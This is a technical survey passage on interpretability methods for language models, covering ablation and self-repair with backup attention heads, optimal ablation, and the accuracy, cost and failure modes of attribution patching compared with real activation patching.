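*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) retells an analogy for this kind of redundancy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causality. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would be fatal. If only one soldier holds fire, the prisoner still dies, so testing the soldiers one at a time makes neither seem responsible. The prisoner survives only if both hold fire, so they have to be tested together to show their responsibility.

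Edin and colleagues found the same structure inside single attention heads. For example, a head with attention weights $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ over three positions whose values are $[1, 1, 0]$ outputs $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$. Ablating the first position's attention score before the softmax moves all the weight to the second position, so the output is still 1. Ablating only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Ablating both scores moves the weight to the third position, and the output drops to 0.

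The gradient fails here too. If $s_j$ is the attention weight at position $j$, $v_j$ the value there and $o$ the head's output, the slope of the output with respect to the attention score $a_j$ is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial a_j} = s_j\,(v_j - o).$$

For the first position this is $0.5 \times (1 - 1) = 0$. An attention score affects the output only if the value at its position differs from the average the head computes. Softmax saturation does not cause this zero, because the two positions have equal weight.

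Edin and colleagues found this attention self-repair in every input they tested. It occurred on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input, depending on the model and dataset, though the counts also depend on their similarity thresholds. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together did more damage than the sum of the two separate ablations. They based a modified backward pass on this finding, but acknowledge that a joint effect isn't always the right target. If an intervention would change only one attention score, the small individual effect is the correct answer.

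### One component or a set

GPT-2 small has well-documented redundancy on the Mary-and-John task. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and eight backup heads can do the same job. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found that ablating all three name movers reduced the gap between the two names' logits by only 0.28, from 2.57. Ablating the name movers and backups together had 1.9 times the effect of adding up their individual effects.

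Backups are hard to find because they can look exactly like irrelevant components. We can write the OR gate as $f = a + b(1-a)$, where $a$ is the primary component and $b$ is a backup that supplies whatever $a$ doesn't. When $a = 1$, the slope with respect to $b$ is 0 and removing $b$ has no effect, just as for a component with no connection to the output. But once $a$ is gone, removing $b$ lowers the output by 1. Gong and colleagues prove more generally that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can always separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

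Their method measures each head's ablation effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, where chance is 50%. The rate was 67% for the best of four scores computed on the intact model, and 58% for integrated gradients, which gives a backup half the credit in the toy OR gate. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage to the output, the method's rate fell to 40%, so it was detecting backups for the name movers and not just a weakened model.

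Removing several components together requires choosing which ones to remove. The heads of GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and testing every combination soon becomes impossible. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) nevertheless uses an ideal standard that covers all combinations. Parts of a model's weights count as unimportant only if any selection of them can be removed, wholly or partly, without changing the output. In practice, the study tests random selections and ones that an optimizer has chosen to do as much damage as possible. When both inputs of an OR gate are on, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged, so a single-ablation test would label both unimportant. That label fails the stricter standard because removing both inputs together changes the output.

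### Dormant backups and standing counterweights

The word "repair" suggests that something switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing does. They gave four models true and false statements and found, in each model, one or two neurons that carried about half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They then varied the signal in those neurons from its normal strength ($\lambda = 1$) through neutral (0) to its value for the opposite verdict (−1), and measured how much each downstream component $r$ supported the correct answer. The result was close to a straight line,

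$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Of the 81 downstream directions that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. A negative slope means that the component counteracts the signal, even in the undamaged model. Ablation weakens the signal and therefore the counteracting effect, which looks like compensation. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at intermediate strengths well, whereas a component that switched on at some threshold would have produced a bend.

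However, a dormant component's contribution can still change linearly. In the OR gate, the contribution of $b$ is $1 - a$, which is linear in $a$ and zero at the clean value of $a$. The evidence also doesn't establish that standing opposition explains self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and in the GPT-2 name task only seven of the ten heads they could reach followed the law.

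Opposition between components is common in undamaged models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly cancel each other's contributions in five of seven model families. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer often pushed in the direction of the removed contribution instead of against it. GPT-2, where the best-known backup heads were found, is one of the two families without this pattern, so the pattern cannot explain those heads.

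The amount of repair may also depend on model size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the name task in six Pythia models, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. In each model, they compared ablations that removed 0.5 logits of direct contribution from the heads that retrieve the right name. Overall, the 410-million-parameter model gained 0.05 logits, while the 12-billion-parameter model lost 0.38.

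Much of the difference came from heads that lower the logit of whatever name the model is about to output. In the clean run, these heads cancelled 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the small model could regain more when the signal weakened and the heads cancelled less. Although this is only one task, the result makes it risky to compare removal effects between models of different sizes, because a head with almost no effect in a small model may do the same job as a head with a large effect in a big one.

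### The replacement value

The effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces it. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in the last layer of a small Pythia model by replacing its output with zeros, with its average output, or with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation). Zero ablation could raise the correct token's logit even where the head had been contributing to it. In that architecture, only normalization follows the head, so the gain came entirely from how normalization rescaled the remaining output.

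Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the harm from an ablation into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information the component was carrying. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement itself, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or put later layers in a state they never met in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. To keep spoofing as small as possible, they replace the component with the constant that does the least damage:

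$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's normal output, $M_A(x,a)$ is its output with component $A$ fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures the difference. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and a mixture cannot beat the best constant in it.

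For the median head or MLP block on the name task, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of what the usual methods measured was therefore spoofing. The ranking of components also changed. Patching from a prompt with different names, which disturbs the model relatively little, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with optimal ablation but only 0.59 with zero ablation. Optimal ablation does not solve the problem of redundancy, because in an OR gate $b$ still keeps the output at 1 whatever constant replaces $a$.

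### Evidence from trained networks

In 2018, before the work on self-repair in language models, Ari Morcos and colleagues reported that a neuron's selectivity for one class in an image classifier was a poor predictor of how much ablating it hurt accuracy. The usual interpretation was that selective neurons mattered less than people had thought. McGrath and colleagues caution that a small total effect in such studies may also reflect compensation further downstream.

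*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) tests the different meanings on the same model. Oskin trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components, each an MLP neuron or a single channel of an attention head. For a typical prediction, 53 components supplied 90% of the net direct contribution to the predicted token's logit. Removing the top 13 together was enough to change the prediction. Eight components could produce the token when Oskin zeroed all the others at that position and let the rest of the sequence run normally.

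The eight sufficient components were mostly not the eight largest contributors, which reproduced the token on only 7% of predictions. Predictions often had more than one sufficient set. Two searches from different starting points found sets with no components in common about a fifth of the time, as one would expect from something like an OR gate. Removing the largest contributors lowered the logit by only 42% to 50% of the sum of their direct effects. The replacement value made little difference to which predictions changed after a removal, but Oskin reports that it matters a great deal in tests of sufficiency, where nearly everything at the position is replaced.

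*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied models that had lost an earlier skill. Transplanting activations restored the skill in 19 of 32 cases, but averaging out up to 256 of the activation coordinates that best encoded it did not change its accuracy in any of the 32. Information can be enough to restore a behaviour even when the model does not normally depend on it.

Ablating a component may have a large effect that has little to do with the behaviour under study. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used integrated gradients to select heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models, then compared ablating them with ablating random components of the same number and type. On Boolean logic, the same components scored highly across examples, but ablating them was barely worse than ablating random ones. On the other tasks, the selected components were clearly necessary,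 but ablating the components selected for a different task lowered accuracy by almost as much, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Many of the selected components were MLP blocks that matter for almost everything the model does.

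## Attribution patching as an estimate of many interventions

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component, whereas attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with a single gradient computation. The method came out of a project at Anthropic in February and March 2022. In the 2023 write-up, *Attribution Patching*, Nanda calls the project incomplete and credits a colleague, Chris Olah, with suggesting gradients. The first-order Taylor approximation it uses was older, and Kramár and colleagues trace it to papers from 2016 and 2017 on making image networks smaller and faster. The new idea was to apply it to the difference between two matched prompts.

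### From two prompts to a score for every component

The analyst runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores every activation, then does the same with the clean prompt. A backward pass from the clean prompt's metric $M$ gives the gradient with respect to each activation. The estimated effect of patching component $n$ is the dot product of its change in activation and its gradient:

$$\hat I(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{corrupted}}) - n(x_{\text{clean}})\big)^{\top}\left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial n}\right|_{x_{\text{clean}}}.$$

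In pseudocode, the whole method takes a few lines:

```
corrupted_acts, _  = forward(model, corrupted_prompt)
clean_acts, logits = forward(model, clean_prompt)
grads = backward(metric(logits), clean_acts)

for n in components:
    score[n] = sum((corrupted_acts[n] - clean_acts[n]) * grads[n])
```

Hanna and colleagues note that the formula is essentially an older score for input tokens, applied to an internal activation instead of a token's vector. The older score multiplies the gradient by the difference from a baseline.

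For example, suppose a head's output has two entries, $(3, 1)$ on the clean prompt and $(2, 0)$ on the corrupted one, and the rest of the network turns them into the metric $M = a_1 a_2$. The metric is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. At the clean activation, the slopes are $(a_2, a_1) = (1, 3)$. Both entries fall by 1, so the score is $1 \times (-1) + 3 \times (-1) = -4$. The true change from patching the head is −3. The estimate has the right sign and roughly the right size, but it isn't exact because each slope is calculated with the other entry held fixed, and patching changes both.

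Attribution patching scores can be added within a layer because each score is linear in the change in activation. A head's score over a whole prompt is the sum of its scores at each position, and an attention layer's score is the sum of its heads' scores. Nanda warns against adding scores across layers. Part of the effect of a head in layer 7 may pass through a head in layer 8, and adding their scores would count that part twice. The effects measured by actually patching the components may not add up even within a layer, since two components can perform the same function.

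### The cost of scoring everything

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the whole procedure takes about as much as four forward passes, almost regardless of the number of components. Nanda estimates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs, or 30,000 times as much compute as attribution patching. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt. By the same calculation, patching each of them would take nearly 700 million times as much compute as attribution patching.

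Nanda concedes that this comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that matter. But a study usually needs many prompts, which multiplies the number of runs. Li and Subramani used gradient methods to score the MLP neurons of models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples per task. These models have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons, so patching the neurons one at a time, each at all positions together, would take at least 229 million runs per task.

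Each additional corrupted prompt requires only one more forward pass, because the gradient is computed on the clean prompt and can be reused. Estimating zero ablation requires no corrupted prompt, and Nanda does this with attention weights to see which connections matter in any piece of text. Without a second prompt for contrast, though, heads that only establish that a name should come next may also score highly on the Mary-and-John task.

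### Which prompt supplies the gradient

Nanda takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and estimates the effect of restoring clean activations. Kramár and colleagues take it on the clean prompt and estimate the effect of removing them. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) does the same for connections between components. This is again the choice between testing sufficiency and testing necessity. In the AND gate, the slope for one input is 1 at the clean point and 0 at the corrupted point, and in the OR gate the reverse holds. A component can therefore top one list and be missing from the other even if both estimates are exact.

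The approximation error also depends on the direction of the patch. In the two-entry example, the slopes at the corrupted activation are $(0, 2)$, so the estimated effect of restoring the head is +2, but the true effect is +3. The gradient therefore underestimates the effect of restoration, although it overestimated the effect of removal. Halfway between the two activations, at $(2.5, 0.5)$, the slopes are $(0.5, 2.5)$, and the estimate for removal is −3, which is exact.

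*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) finds that midpoint gradients also come close to the measured effect in a language model. When the prompt set contains every pair in both directions, starting-point gradients have about twice the error of midpoint gradients, with the opposite sign. However, setting one component halfway while leaving the others unchanged takes a separate run for each component, so this method saves no runs over patching each component directly.

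Kramár and colleagues mostly tested removal. When they measured restoration on the name task, their improved version of attribution patching did noticeably worse, and they had no satisfactory explanation. For both removal and restoration, Nanda advises taking the gradient on a prompt the model handles normally. The replacement activations can be much more unusual because they enter the formula only through a subtraction.

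### Averaging over prompts

One prompt pair gives a noisy picture, so researchers average over many. If a head raises the metric by 1 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other half, the average of its signed effects is 0, while the average of their absolute values is 1. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio,

$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x I(n;x)\right|}{\sum_x |I(n;x)|},$$

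where $I(n;x)$ is the effect of component $n$ on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Cancellation was frequent across the sentences of the name task.

Both Kramár and colleagues and Syed and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging their estimates. Otherwise, small errors in a few estimates could bring a component's average close to zero, and the search would miss it. However, Kramár and colleagues want to estimate the absolute value of the signed average, so some components with high scores will have little average effect. Absolute values also prevent random errors from averaging out, which inflates the scores of components that do nothing. This is reasonable for a first search, but the averages are poor estimates of effect size.

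The sign matters again when choosing which components to keep. Hanna and colleagues select by absolute score. Selecting the highest signed scores would produce a smaller model that performs the task better, but it would leave out components that work against the right answer, even though they contribute to the original model's behavior.

### What to count as a component

Nanda compared attribution patching with real patching on the name task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of heads and for their queries, keys and values, but bad for the residual stream and the first MLP layer. Patching a single head is a small change because the head contributes only a small share of the residual stream, whereas replacing the whole stream at one position is a large change. Kramár and colleagues suggest ordinary patching for whole layers. Models usually have few enough layers to make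 this practical, so the poor estimates there tend to matter less.

Scoring the parts of an attention head separately can reveal more than scoring the whole head. If a head's query is the same on both prompts, the query's score and its real patching effect are both exactly zero, even when the head's values matter a great deal. Kramár and colleagues therefore score the query, key, value and output separately.

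Attribution patching can score an MLP neuron using either the input to its nonlinearity or the output. Real patching gives the same result for both, but attribution patching does not. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input is −1 on the clean prompt and 2 on the corrupted one, and each unit of its output adds 0.5 to the metric. Patching raises the output from 0 to 2 and the metric by 1. The slope with respect to the neuron's input is 0 at −1, so the score based on the input is $3 \times 0 = 0$. The score based on the output is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is exact. Kramár and colleagues use the output, which leaves one fewer nonlinear step for the gradient to approximate.

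### The metric

The logit difference suits attribution patching because it is a linear function of the final logits. Kramár and colleagues nevertheless used the negative log probability of the correct token in their main experiments. A logit difference requires choosing a specific wrong answer, and that choice can be arbitrary when several completions are plausible. In their tests on the name task, the metric had little effect on how well the estimates ranked components.

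Nanda recommends against using probability as the metric. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01% on the corrupted prompt and nearly 100% on the clean one. A component that recovers half of the gap in log probability raises the probability to only 1%, so it looks almost irrelevant.

Logit differences can mislead too. If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, the metric might be 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A patch that sets both names' logits to zero moves the metric from −3 to 0. This looks like half the full recovery, although the patch supplied no information about the right name. The problem is avoided if the corrupted prompt uses a third name, so that it favours neither of the original two.

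The metric can also be a value inside the model, such as a later neuron's activation. Nanda expects this to help in very deep models, since the approximation tends to get worse as more layers separate the component from the metric.

### Why KL divergence gives every component a score of zero

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If $p$ is the model's normal output on the clean prompt and $q$ is its output after an intervention, the divergence is

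$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is an attractive metric because it needs no designated right answer and so applies to any task. With real patching it works well. With attribution patching on the clean prompt it fails completely, as Syed and colleagues point out. The divergence can't be negative, and it is zero when the analyst changes nothing, so the clean run is at a minimum, where every slope is zero. The derivative with respect to the logit $z_i$ of token $i$ confirms this:

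$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i.$$

In the clean run, $q = p$, so all of these derivatives are zero. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to every earlier activation is a weighted sum of them, so it is also zero. Suppose the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, and patching a head raises one logit by 1. The probabilities become 73% and 27%, and the divergence rises to 0.12, but the head's attribution score is 0. Every other component also scores 0, so the scores can't be used to rank components.

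One solution is to take the gradient on the corrupted prompt, where $q$ differs from $p$ and the gradient is generally not zero. The analyst can then estimate the effect of restoring activations. Hanna and colleagues instead use integrated gradients, with five steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Only the first four steps contribute to the estimate, because the last is the clean prompt itself, where the gradient is zero.

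### Screening, then real interventions

Nanda presented attribution patching as a way to generate hypotheses, and suggested checking the highest-scoring components with real patching. Kramár and colleagues call this second step "verification". They patch the components one at a time, starting with those whose scores are largest in magnitude.

In this workflow, a false negative is much worse than a false positive, which wastes only one run because verification exposes it. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons and the analyst patches the top 500. If 300 of them turn out not to matter, the analyst has wasted 300 runs. But if an important neuron is at rank 60,000, the analyst would need 60,000 runs to reach it, and nothing in the first 500 results would show that it exists. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge a screening method by the number of forward passes it takes to find and verify the $K$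 components with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. With a perfect ranking that required no compute, this would take $K$ passes.

The right length for the shortlist varies greatly between tasks. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* reports results for Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 14,336 neurons per layer. Reducing the total error to 1% of the total effect required verifying 32 neurons per layer for subject-verb agreement, 2,416 for the name task and 5,664 for recalling facts.

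The paper also tests how best to use a fixed number of real interventions, 256 per layer. One method uses some of them on a representative sample, then shifts all the unverified scores by the sample's median error. Its average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of verifying only the largest scores at the same running time. Both methods found nearly all of the ten largest effects, so verifying only the largest scores is enough for finding the largest effects.

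Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to check what the shortlist has missed. They patch random subsets of components and compare the results for subsets that include a given component with those for subsets that don't. From this they calculate an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the shortlist.

Verification can't reveal dormant backup heads, because it also patches one component at a time. For such cases, Nanda suggests patching the components known to matter and then recomputing the gradients. Each such change requires new passes through the model, but a few passes still take little compute.

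Screening also depends on the scores being related to the real effects. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between the two in π0.5, a model that controls robots. In such a model, a shortlist based on the scores may be little better than one chosen at random. Patching a random sample of low-scoring components as well as the top ones can test this with little compute.

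## How closely gradient scores match measured interventions

Researchers check the accuracy of attribution patching by actually patching the same components and comparing the measured effects with the estimates. In Nanda's comparison on GPT-2 small, the estimates were decent for single heads but bad for the whole residual stream, which suggested that accuracy depends on the size of what is patched. Later studies covered more models and tasks, and their findings range from nearly exact estimates to nearly useless ones, partly because they measure accuracy in different ways.

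### A weak correlation on the docstring task

Syed and colleagues tested edges. Patching an edge is a smaller intervention still, because it changes only what one component receives from another. They used a small transformer that completes a Python function's docstring (its documentation), because patching every edge in a larger model would have taken too much compute. They plotted each edge's attribution score against its measured patching effect, so perfect estimates would all lie on the diagonal.

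The scores fit the measured effects poorly, accounting for only 27% of their variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so an estimated effect of 1 corresponded to a measured effect of about 0.53. Syed and colleagues concluded that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are.

That reading needs a qualification. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line is

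$$\text{slope} = r\,\frac{s_{\text{measured}}}{s_{\text{estimated}}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation and each $s$ is a standard deviation. Here $r = \sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$, so the ratio of the two standard deviations must be about 1.02. The estimates were therefore about as spread out as the measured effects, and there was no general doubling. The slope is shallow because the points are scattered. Edges with high scores are disproportionately ones whose error happened to be upward, so they were overstated about twofold on average. By the same arithmetic, edges with large measured effects were understated by about as much.

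Even so, ranking edges by these scores recovered circuits found in earlier manual studies about as well as a much slower search based on real patching. Scores can evidently be useful for finding components even when they estimate effect sizes poorly.

### Different measures of the same scores

Suppose five components have measured effects of 10, 6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and consider three sets of estimates:

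| Estimates | Correlation | Kendall's τ | Top two found | Median error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 12, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 (all doubled) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 10, 6, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 (smallest three reversed) | 1.00 | 0.4 | 2 of 2 | 0% | 2% |
| 10, 0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (second largest missed) | 0.82 | 0.4 | 1 of 2 | 0% | 36% |

The correlation is Pearson's, which measures how close the points are to a straight line, whatever its slope. Kendall's τ is the share of component pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. The median error is the median of the components' percentage errors, and the total error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

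The doubled scores are perfect for screening, since patching the top of the list finds the right components, but every effect size is wrong. Correlation is unaffected by the doubling, which also limits what one can learn from the 2018 correlations between neuron scores and ablations. The other two sets have the same Kendall's τ, though only the last contains a mistake that matters. This happens because τ gives a swap between two trivial components the same weight as a swap between an important and a trivial one. The median error doesn't reflect the mistake either, because most components were estimated exactly.

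For screening, the relevant measure is recall, the share of truly important components that make the shortlist. For stating effect sizes, it is the absolute error on the reported components.

### Recall in Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues were interested in screening, so they counted the forward passes needed to find and verify the $K$ largest effects. They call this count the cost of verified recall, and a single important component ranked far down the list can account for most of it.

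To compare methods across models, they average this cost over all values of $K$ on a logarithmic scale, with weight $1/K$, so that finding the top 10 and finding the top 1,000 count similarly. They then divide by the cost of a perfect list, so the best possible score is 1.

They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the components were individual neurons at each position, and in another, they were each head's query, key, value and output. They compared attribution patching with several methods that use real interventions but are designed to need fewer of them than patching components one by one in random order. One was subsampling, the random-subset method they also use to check a shortlist for missed components. Another, block patching, divides the components into fixed groups, patches each group together, and then searches the groups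 with the largest effects. Both rely on effects being roughly additive. If two large effects in a block cancel, for example, the block looks unimportant.

Attribution patching clearly outperformed all of these alternatives. For the single prompt pairs, Kramár and colleagues used a name-task sentence, a factual pair (Barcelona and Spain against Beijing and China) and two unrelated passages of ordinary text. The method performed only somewhat worse on the unrelated passages, so it doesn't seem to need carefully matched prompts to rank components well.

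They also averaged effects over whole sets of prompts, one with 120 pairs from the name task and one in which the model must choose between "a" and "an". Attribution patching again did well. Subsampling suits this setting better than block patching because it can draw a new prompt pair for each random subset, while block patching must test every block on every pair.

Recall was still incomplete. On the factual pair in the 12-billion-parameter model, many queries and keys with large effects ranked far down the list. By design, Kramár and colleagues' study presents no evidence on how closely the estimated sizes match the measured ones, and it does not count false positives. The results support using the scores to choose what to patch, at least in this model family, but not reporting them as measured effects.

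### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compares estimated and measured effects on the name task in eight models. It uses 100 prompt pairs, in which the corrupted prompt swaps the roles of the two names, and its metric is a difference between logits. The table gives the Pearson correlation between uncorrected attribution patching and activation patching.

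| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

Attention outputs fit Nanda's account in six of the eight models, with correlations of about 0.88 or more. For the residual stream, the correlation is at most 0.753. MLP outputs vary most, from 0.910 in Gemma 2 2B to 0.006 in GPT-2 large, where the estimates have practically no linear relationship with the measured effects. The largest model, Qwen2 7B, has low correlations on all three, but size can't fully explain this, because GPT-2 small has a lower MLP correlation than any of the larger models except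 GPT-2 large.

The correlation of 0.006 for the MLP layers of GPT-2 large could be largely due to one layer with very bad estimates, even if the estimates for other layers were better, because Pearson's correlation depends heavily on extreme values. In the five-component example, missing the largest effect instead of the second largest would lower the correlation from 0.82 to 0.30, even though the other four estimates would still be exact. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that the estimates for GPT-2 large are particularly unreliable at the first MLP layer, where Nanda also found problems in GPT-2 small.

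*When Attribution Patching Lies* measures errors as percentages and finds a similar division between small and large components. The median error was 4% to 7% for attention heads, compared with 42% to 45% for the residual stream and 46% for the output of whole MLP layers in a Qwen model. For single neurons, the median error was 4% to 6% when scores were based on the neuron's output and 33% to 35% when they were based on the input to its nonlinearity.

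Estimates were even more accurate for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model trained to express an activation as a sum of a few learned features. At two layers of GPT-2 small, the estimated and measured effects of about 2,500 features per layer had a correlation above 0.999.

The error also depends on the replacement value, so accuracy measured with one kind of patching doesn't reliably predict accuracy with another. For attention heads in Gemma 2 2B, the median error was 7% when the replacement activations came from the same prompt with one token randomly replaced, 16% when they came from a different prompt, and 18% when they were zeros.

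### Errors on the largest effects

Most attention heads have little to do with any given behaviour, so a median error of 4% to 7% across heads may not reflect the error for the heads that matter. *When Attribution Patching Lies* also reports a "top-five relative error" for 14 combinations of model and task. This is the average absolute error of the estimates for the five heads with the largest measured effects, divided by the range of the measured effects. Besides the name task, the study used factual completion and a "greater-than" task, in which a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32.

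| Model | Name task | Greater-than | Factual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18.1% | 44.1% | – |
| Pythia 410M | 22.3% | 35.7% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 14.8% | – | 41.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16.5% | 7.4% | 51.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | – | – | 60.8% |

The errors range from about 7% to 69%. An error of 69% is very poor, because scoring all five heads as zero would give an error of at most 100% if at least one head has no effect. The 7% figure needs some caution, because the paper describes the greater-than task as incompatible with Gemma's tokenizer, which splits two-digit numbers, and leaves out most other methods for that task and model.

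The task appears to matter more than the model. All five errors on the name task are below 23%, and all five on the factual task are above 41%. But the name task corrupts prompts by swapping names, while the other two tasks replace a token with a random one, so some of the gap may come from this difference.

For Pythia 410M on factual prompts, the median error over all heads was 4.1%, but the top-five error was 68.7%. The method badly misjudged the heads that mattered most, which the median alone would not show.

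A higher rank correlation did not always mean smaller errors on the most important heads. Kendall's τ between the estimated and measured rankings of heads, averaged over prompts, ranged from 0.35 to 0.72, which means that between 68% and 86% of pairs were in the right order. It was highest for factual completion in Gemma 2 2B, where the top-five error was 52%, and lowest for the name task in Pythia 410M, where that error was 22%.

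The effect of these errors on a search depends on the length of the shortlist. On the name task, the five highest-scoring heads included on average 78% to 88% of the true top five, depending on the model. On factual completion they included 31% to 47%, so patching only those five heads would usually miss more than half of the true top five.

Longer lists of high-scoring heads help, but they can still miss important ones. In GPT-2 small, the 20 highest-scoring heads on the name task included 19 of the true top 20, but omitted one that anyone trying to explain the behaviour would want to know about. Head 11 in layer 4 had the seventh-largest measured effect of all 144 heads (0.765), but its estimated effect was only 0.174, which ranked it 27th. Patching the top 27 heads instead of the top 20 would have found it.

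### Stating effect sizes

Some recent figures are much better. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* scores every neuron in a layer of Gemma 2 9B and, on three tasks, finds total errors of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect before any correction. Plain attribution patching met a 2% error target in seven of nine combinations of model and task, which included models with up to 32 billion parameters. The other two needed only 16 neurons patched per layer to meet it.

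These numbers are compatible with the 61% top-five error for attention heads in the same Gemma model, because they concern neurons, use a different metric, and add up errors over a whole layer. A low total can also include a few large errors. In a separate example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the error.

More accurate estimates of effect sizes do not always improve screening. In one test on the name task in Qwen3 8B, a different way of choosing which heads to patch lowered the average error by 11% but also lowered recall of the ten largest effects from 99.2% to 97.0%.

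Using more prompts does not reliably remove the errors either. After averaging effects over 100 prompts in two Qwen models, the same study found that the remaining errors mostly had the same sign across heads, with a net sum equal to 81% to 96% of the sum of their absolute values. Averaging does not cancel errors that recur in the same direction, so more prompts can make an estimate more stable without making it more accurate. A researcher should therefore patch a head before claiming that it accounts for, say, 40% of a behaviour.

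## Where the linear approximation goes wrong

Attribution patching would be exact if the metric were a linear function of every activation. Nanda lists five nonlinear operations in a transformer: the softmax over attention scores, the activation functions in MLPs, the multiplication of values by attention weights, layer normalization, and the final softmax. The multiplication of queries by keys is also nonlinear. Some of these operations make the estimate too small for important components, while others make it too large for minor ones.

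### The terms that the gradient leaves out

If patching moves an activation from $a$ to $a+\delta$, the exact effect on the metric is

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the attribution patching score. In the second, $H$ is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives at the starting point), so this term measures how fast the slope changes in the direction of the patch. The remainder $\Phi$ covers everything else, including changes in curvature between $a$ and $a+\delta$.

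Doubling a patch $\delta$ doubles the first-order term of the Taylor expansion and quadruples the second-order term. *When Attribution Patching Lies* bounds the remainder by $L_3\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L_3$ limits how fast the Hessian changes between the original and patched activations, so doubling the patch multiplies this bound by eight. Sometimes the first-order term is zero, as with KL divergence on the clean prompt, where every gradient is zero.

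For a typical attention head, the quadratic term accounts for most of the error. Adding it to the estimates for GPT-2 small lowered the median error from 5.1% to 1.3%. The correction is less reliable for important heads. Attribution patching badly underestimated head 11 in layer 4 on the name task, and the quadratic term accounted for only about 40% of the missing effect, with the rest in the remainder. On the same task in Pythia 410M, adding the quadratic term raised the average error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%.

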